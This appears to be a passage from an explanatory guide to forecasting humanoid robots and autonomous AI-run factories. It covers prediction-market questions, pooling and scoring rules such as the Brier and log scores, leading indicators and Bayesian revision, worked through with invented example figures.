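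Some estimates conflict with other evidence. In October 2025, 23 forecasters answering Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected 3.47 million humanoids to be sold for domestic tasks before 2031. If yearly shipments grow at a constant percentage rate from about 54,000 in 2026 to the 510,000 that IDC forecasts for 2030, only about 1.1 million will be sold for all purposes in those five years. The deadline is also unclear, because the title says "before 2031" but the question is due to resolve on 31 December 2029. At that growth rate, almost half of the 1.1 million would be sold in 2030, which the earlier deadline excludes.

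Manifold's users bet play money, and the price serves as a probability. In July 2025, the price for *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030* stood at 52%. The robot has to do household chores with high reliability, backed by public and credible documentation, but it can be developed anywhere and sold at any price. The $20,000 question limits the price and doesn't mention reliability, so neither event implies the other. A price that old is weak evidence of what traders think now, since the $20,000 forecast moved 29 percentage points in nine months.

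### A model car and a two-hour conversation

Two older Metaculus questions are about when general AI will arrive, and only one includes a physical task. The first is about "weakly general AI", a single system that passes a Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation), a test of common sense and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old Atari game. The second, about the "first general AI system", also requires the system to assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. Forecasters have generally expected the second system several years after the first, but that gap is not necessarily the time robots will take to catch up.

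But the second system also has to meet harder mental conditions. It must pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners who can send pictures and sound, and score highly in programming and across dozens of academic subjects. It doesn't have to learn the Atari game, so its requirements aren't just the weaker system's with physical skills added.

The gap can be much longer than the delay due to robotics. Suppose that, once the weaker system exists, the long conversation and the model car are each equally likely to take another 2, 4 or 8 years, independently of each other. The median delay for the car alone is 4 years. Both are ready within 4 years in only four of the nine equally likely combinations, so the median delay for the pair is 8 years. Forecasting the robotics part would require a separate question about the model car.

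### Forecasts from people with something to sell

Companies know things that outsiders don't, such as their order books and failure rates. They also have a reason to predict early dates, which help them attract investors, customers and staff. Buntz (2025), in *The $15 billion bet*, quotes an executive at RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, who believes many homes will have a humanoid, but probably not until 2030. That forecast is modest by the industry's standards, but RealSense still has a commercial interest in it because it would sell cameras for those robots.

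Banks can earn fees from companies whose markets they forecast, but they also have clients who lose money if the forecast is wrong. Buntz reports that Bank of America predicted 18,000 humanoid shipments for 2025. Later counts ranged from about 13,000 to nearly 18,000, which puts the bank's forecast at the top of the range. But most of the year had passed when the article appeared, and a good estimate of the current year is no evidence that the bank can forecast 2035 accurately.

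A useful way to correct a company's forecast is to compare its earlier promises with what happened and adjust the new date by the same amount. Carmakers missed every date on Brooks's list that had come due, so their dates deserved almost no weight. The risks a company takes are also better evidence than what it says in an interview. If a robot maker agrees to pay a customer for every hour its machines stand idle, the agreement is some evidence of how much repair it expects them to need. Sceptics, including Brooks, can also have a stake in what they predict.

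### Pooling the forecasts

Several forecasts of the same event can be combined into one. The median is the middle forecast when they are in order. Another method uses odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25 and 90% becomes 9. To average n forecasts, multiply their odds and take the nth root:

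Pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

Dividing the pooled odds by one plus the pooled odds turns them back into a probability. The table shows the results of these methods for five invented forecasts, and then with one forecast changed at a time.

| Forecasts | Plain average | Median | Averaged odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 90% | 30% | 20% | 23% |
| The highest becomes 99.9% | 32% | 20% | 43% |
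| The lowest becomes 0.01% | 30% | 20% | 9% |

The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outer forecasts are, but averaged odds depend on it heavily. Going from 90% to 99.9% multiplies the odds by 111, and a single forecast of 0% would make the pooled result 0% regardless of the others. Giving extreme forecasts this much weight is reasonable if the forecaster's record justifies such confidence, but nobody has a long record of forecasting robots. One precaution is to treat anything above 99% as 99% and anything below 1% as 1%, which changes the last two results to 32% and 20%.

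People tend to fall into two camps on this subject, which can make the median unstable. If four forecasters say 10% and five say 80%, the median is 80%, but it drops to 10% if one of the five changes sides. Publishing both camps' numbers is then more honest than publishing any pooled figure.

Pooling forecasts can also understate the combined evidence. Suppose three people start from 25%, and each has an independent piece of evidence that doubles the odds. Each arrives at 40%, so their average is also 40%. But someone with all three pieces of evidence would double the odds three times and arrive at 73%. With robots, the danger is usually overstating the evidence, since most forecasters have watched the same demonstration videos and are counting the same evidence again.

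Survey results need further analysis because each respondent gives only a few points on a probability curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. Grace and colleagues take the plain average of the curves. If three respondents gave the event a 90%, 40% and 20% chance of happening by a certain year, this method would make that year the 50% date, although two of the three thought the event would probably not happen by then.

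### Checking the 21%

The example's estimate for skill was 50% by the start of 2040. The 2023 survey can supply a floor. For machines that beat people at every task, a straight line between 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047 gives about 34% by then. Nearly all of the 10% chance by 2027 can be ruled out, because robots that fail in almost half of household trials won't outdo people at everything by that year. Removing it and rescaling leaves (34 − 10) / 90, or 27%. The same method gives about 11% for full automation of occupations. The skill estimate is above both floors, but this is a weak check, since any estimate of 27% or more would have passed.

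The Metaculus questions provide an optimistic check on the example. The forecast of August 2032 for a house built by robots is close to the start of 2032, the middle of the example's three dates for robots reaching 99% success on all the work in the cluster. Building one house is an easier test, so the same 16 forecasters might well choose a later date for the cluster. A $500 billion manufacturing project would make it easier to find an owner willing to send the staff home, but the example already assumes an 80% chance of finding one.

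None of this is a strong enough reason to change the 21% estimate. The forecaster could check it more directly by showing the milestone's full rules to ten people who haven't seen the estimate, including some who repair factory machines for a living, and collecting their probabilities before they talk to one another. If their median were 3%, the forecaster should ask what obstacle they had in mind before averaging any numbers, because the list of conditions may not include it.

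## Reporting, scoring and revising the forecast

The comparison left the estimate for the empty factory at 21% by the end of 2040. One percentage for one date isn't much help to a grid planner who cares about 2035, or to a critic who wants to know before 2040 how the forecast is doing. The forecaster therefore adds more dates: 5% by the end of 2035, 40% by 2050, 50% by 2060 and 80% ever. (These four figures are assumptions that roughly fit the reasoning behind the 21%.)

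### Five ways to present one forecast

| Form | For the empty factory | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Single year | 2060 | The 21% chance by 2040 and the 20% chance of never |
| Range | 2037 to 2060 | How much probability lies outside it |
| Table of cumulative probabilities | 5% by 2035, 21% by 2040, and so on | The years in between, and the reasons |
| Curve with a chance of never | A line that levels off at 80% | Which points the forecaster actually thought about |
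| Scenarios | A fast world and a slow one | How likely each one is |

A single year is easy to remember, but a reader who sees only "2060" may conclude that nothing will happen before then.

A range is often the easiest form of forecast to act on. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) point out in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* that people threatened by a flood can use "likely 6 to 9 hours from now" more easily than a graph. But a range needs a stated probability. The range "2037 to 2060" has only a 40% probability here, even though it looks cautious. There is a 10% chance of arrival before it and a 50% chance of arrival after it or never. An 80% range from the same forecast would start in 2037 and have no end date.

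A curve gives a probability for every year, including years nobody considered. Drawing one through the figures above would put the chance by the end of 2047 at about 34%, but that number is only a linear interpolation between two guesses.

Scenarios are the best way to explain why several conditions might be met together. But each detail that makes a scenario more vivid also makes it less likely, because one more thing has to come true. Readers may also mistake a scenario's date for the forecast. AI 2027, for example, has a single year in its title, but the medians in the forecast behind it ranged from 2027 to 2032.

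For most purposes, the table of probabilities should come first, with the chance that the event never happens as its last row. A short scenario can then explain the reasons for the probabilities.

### An entry for the empty factory

A published entry could look like this. Everything in it is invented for the example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date of issue | 31 December 2026, version 1 |
| Definition | A cluster of plants that makes robots and their main parts runs for 365 days in a row at half its normal output or more. Nobody does physical work on site or steers a machine from elsewhere. The full rules are attached |
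| Probabilities | 1% by the end of 2030, 5% by 2035, 21% by 2040, 40% by 2050, 50% by 2060, 80% ever |
| Condition most likely to be last | Skill, especially at jobs nobody planned for |
| Main assumptions | Errors halve every 8 to 24 months. Robots can clear 99% of one another's failures. There is an 80% chance of finding a willing owner and insurer |
| Method | Equal weight for the history of earlier machines and for the four separate conditions |
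| Judge | An independent auditor with access to the site's records |
| Scoring dates | The end of 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 2060 |
| Next review | 30 September 2027 |

Naming the last condition lets readers use their own estimates. Someone who is sure that robots will have the skill years before 2040 can raise the probability for skill from 50% to 100%, and the probability for enough robots from 75% to 95%, the figure that applies when there are years to prepare. The four conditions then give 42% instead of 17%.

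A forecast about shipments needs a named data source instead of an auditor, because the counts for the first half of 2026 differ so much. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports another count, a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000 humanoids. A question about whether makers would ship at least 25,000 would have resolved as yes using the alliance's count, but as no using Counterpoint's or Smart Analytics Global's.

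### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

(p − o)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a cheap general-purpose robot arriving before 2030 at 45% in October 2025 and 74% in July 2026.

| Forecast | Score if the robot arrives in time | Score if it doesn't |
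|---|---|---|
| 74% | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The score comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and worried that forecasters would play the scoring system instead of saying what they believed. With his rule this doesn't pay. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but publishes p, the expected score is

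(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q.

A score is hard to interpret without another forecast's score to compare it with. Brier gives an example of ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19. His original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large as those of the modern version. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 30% every time would have earned a worse score of 0.42, so the forecaster could evidently tell wet days from dry ones. For robots, the forecast based only on earlier machines could serve as the comparison.

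One result is also weak evidence about a forecaster. Suppose we trust the 74% and 45% forecasts equally, and the cheap robot doesn't arrive in time, so they score 0.55 and 0.20. Despite that large gap, we should then trust the 45% forecast only about twice as much as the other, because this outcome had a 55% chance under the 45% forecast and a 26% chance under the 74% one.

The main alternative is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. All of Metaculus' scores are based on it, according to the site's *Scores FAQ*. The log score punishes false certainty much more than the Brier score does. If an event happens after one person gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 1.00, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Someone who said 0% gets minus infinity, so people who think autonomous industry is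 impossible should probably check which scoring rule applies before they give a probability.

### Scoring dates that haven't arrived

A table of dates is a series of yes-or-no forecasts, each of which can be scored once its date has passed. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a rule for scoring answers that come in order, such as date ranges. Such a rule averages the scores for each boundary between ranges, so a forecast gets partial credit for being close.

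Here is that method applied to the entry above and to an imaginary optimist who gives 10% by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2040.

| Scored at the end of | What has happened | Entry | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | No completed run | 0.001 | 0.13 |
| 2040 | No completed run | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 2040 | A run finished in 2038 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The entry is far ahead at the end of 2035 but could prove the worse forecast three years later, because a score in 2035 covers only its first two dates.

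For a full curve, the sum becomes an integral. Let F(s) be the forecast probability that the event has happened by time s, and let o(s) be 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The score up to a cut-off date τ is

∫₀^τ (F(s) − o(s))² ds

Without the cut-off, this is the continuous ranked probability score. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* describes it as the Brier score integrated over all thresholds, which here are dates. Taggart and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology explain that the version with a cut-off still rewards honest forecasts, as long as events that haven't happened yet stay in the calculation.

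Leaving out events that haven't happened yet can make the wrong forecaster look best. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products that fail after a few months, along with several invented forecasters. When they scored only the 21% of products that had failed by four months, the best forecaster lost to one who had the same information but always predicted failure too early. When they scored every product with a six-month cut-off, the best forecaster won. Similarly, a 2035 review of robot forecasts that counted only the milestones already reached would favor people who always predict early arrival.

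They also show that medians and other percentiles can be scored fairly with a cut-off, but average dates can't, because an average depends on how late the late cases are.

Some parts of a forecast can't be confirmed for decades, if ever. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, so if it hasn't arrived by then, she scores at least 0.25 for that date. Lee gave it less than 10% within twenty years, so he would score less than 0.01 for the same date. That would show Lee was right to expect a long wait, but his median of 50 years couldn't be judged for another 40. The 20% for "never" in the factory entry can't be confirmed, because a run that hasn't happened by 2100 could still happen later.

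### "No earlier than" needs a "by"

A claim that something will happen no earlier than 2035 in effect gives it a low probability, perhaps 10%, of happening by the end of 2034. The claim gets the same score whether the event happens in 2036 or never.

The remedy is to add an upper limit, as in "at most 10% before 2035 and at least 80% by 2055". Brooks, for example, predicted that a major city would ban parking and human-driven cars from a sizeable area no earlier than 2027 and no later than 2031. In his July 2026 review, he counted the lower limit as safe, since hardly any city had even considered such a ban, but admitted that the upper limit was in serious danger of being missed. If he had given only the lower limit, his prediction would have scored perfectly despite being far too optimistic.

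A forecaster who can't name an upper limit, because the event may never happen, should publish the chance of never instead.

### Four signs to watch

Forecasts take a long time to score, so it helps to follow evidence that appears sooner. In their exchange with Lee, Cotra would look over the next two to three years at how fast robot hands improve and how many humanoid robots are built in factories. Lee mostly agrees and adds cost and ease of repair. Cotra would also track how many people AI production still needs. None of these is a measurement yet, so the table suggests a data series for each.

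| Sign | Series | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hand quality | Share of Holson's 30 chores that a robot completes 99% of the time | Nobody has published one |
| Humanoid numbers | Humanoids delivered to factories and warehouses per half-year, and the share still working a year later | About 4,000 delivered in the first half of 2026; the share is unknown |
| Cost and repairability | Total cost per working hour, and hours of repair labour per 1,000 working hours | About $11 an hour on Agility's assumptions; no repair figures |
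| People still needed | Number of people without whom AI production would stop | Tens of millions, by Cotra's guess |

The graph should show robot hand quality as two lines, one for the best hand at any price (Cotra asks whether anyone could build a great one for $100 million) and one for the best hand on sale for less than, say, $10,000. If only the first rises, the remaining problem is manufacturing.

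Total shipments are the easiest series to find, but they are also the most easily misread. CGTN (2026) reports IDC's estimate that AgiBot shipped about 5,200 humanoids in 2025, of which only 1,300 were full-size. Deliveries to industry are a better measure of factory use. Counterpoint Research forecast that logistics, manufacturing and car-making would take 72% of the humanoids installed in 2027. Manufacturing and warehousing took 18% in the first half of 2026, so industry's share would have to rise sharply for the forecast to be right. Counterpoint Research also reports that UBTECH has raised its 2026 target for its factory model from 2,000–3,000 units to 5,000. The target isn't evidence of deliveries, but it can be checked against them when the year ends.

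Forecasters need to use the same source at each review. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier. A forecaster who used that figure this year and Counterpoint's 18% next year would wrongly conclude that the share had collapsed.

To estimate cost, the forecaster should use the lifetime that the oldest robots have reached, not the one their maker assumes. Customers who share their maintenance records are a better source for this figure than manufacturers.

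The number of people still needed is the hardest to measure. Cotra suggests starting with a map of the supply chain, for example by asking how much of TSMC's physical work is already done by machines. The total then depends heavily on the counting rule. Suppose a copper mine employs 2,000 people and 1% of its copper ends up in AI hardware. Counting by share of output adds 20 people to the total. But if nobody can run a hundredth of a mine, the whole workforce should count, which adds 2,000. The second rule fits Lee's point about scattered jobs better.

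Even a rough series of estimates could be enough to distinguish between the two forecasts. If the number today is 30 million, getting down to a thousand takes about 15 halvings, or one every 8 months over Cotra's ten years and one every 40 months over Lee's fifty. After three years, the total would be about 1.4 million at the faster pace and 16 million at the slower one. The decline may not be that smooth, and the total could rise for a while if AI companies build a lot of new chip plants, so it would be sensible to track the number of people per unit of computing as well.

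### Working out a revision

A forecaster should write down what each sign would mean before seeing it. Take the two-world model, in which a fast and a slow world are equally likely and the specialists' figures give a 24.8% chance of a completed run by the end of 2035. (This is the more optimistic forecast from the earlier example, not the published 21% for 2040.)

Suppose the sign is that Counterpoint counts at least 12,000 humanoids delivered to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2027, three times as many as in the first half of 2026. IT之家 reports that Counterpoint expects clearer growth in industrial use in those months of 2027, so the sign is at least possible. The forecaster assumes it has a 60% chance of appearing in the fast world and a 20% chance in the slow one.

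If it appears, Bayes' rule gives the new weight of the fast world:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%

The chance of a completed run is 49.0% in the fast world and 0.7% in the slow one, so the revised forecast is

0.75 × 49.0% + 0.25 × 0.7% = 36.9%

If the sign doesn't appear, the fast world's weight falls to a third and the forecast falls to 16.8%. The forecaster gives the sign a 40% chance of appearing, so the weighted average of the two revised forecasts is 0.4 × 36.9% + 0.6 × 16.8% = 24.8%, the same as the forecast before the update. This is a useful check because if both results would raise the forecast, either the forecast is already too low or one of the assumed chances is wrong.

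The calculation treats the sign only as evidence about which world we are in. If those 12,000 robots would also make it easier to equip the cluster, the forecaster has to adjust the figure for having enough robots separately.

Some revisions follow from the passage of time alone. If nobody has completed a run by the end of 2035, the 5% that the published entry gave to those years drops out, and the chance by 2040 becomes (21 − 5) / (100 − 5), or about 17%. If no cluster is running empty in early January 2040, the chance for that deadline drops to zero almost a year before it, because the run takes 365 days.

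### Counting the same news twice

Suppose IDC also reports that deliveries to factories have tripled. IDC is counting the same robots as Counterpoint, so once Counterpoint has reported the increase, IDC will probably report it too in either world. If the chance of that is 90% in the fast world and 80% in the slow one, the second report raises the forecast only from 36.9% to 37.9%. Reusing the 60% and 20% from Counterpoint's report would overcount the evidence, raising the fast world's weight to 90% and the forecast to 44.1%.

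Double counting is harder to notice when the signs look different. Falling prices, rising shipments and new gearbox plants may all result from one Chinese subsidy programme. Before using a sign, the forecaster should estimate how likely it was given the signs already counted, and use that probability in Bayes' rule.

### Keeping the question fixed

Suppose a cluster runs with nobody inside for 340 days, and then a technician walks in to free a jammed press. Optimists will say this is close enough, and sceptics may claim they always meant two years. Under the published rules, the run has failed. It is still remarkable evidence, and the forecaster should raise the probability of a full run, but must score the original forecast by the rules as they stood when it was issued.

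Sometimes a definition turns out to be bad, as Brooks found with robotaxis that rely on remote helpers. The forecaster can then publish a second entry with new wording, probabilities and issue date, while leaving the original open to be scored. Forecasters should also say whether each revision comes from new evidence, a corrected mistake or a change of method, so that readers don't mistake a corrected formula for new evidence about robots.

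The final score should also count earlier versions of the forecast. Good Judgment Open does this by comparing each forecaster's Brier score with the median forecaster's every day. Someone who says 20% for nine years and 90% in the tenth, just before the event happens, gets an average Brier score of 0.58 over the ten years, but would get 0.01 if only the last version were scored.
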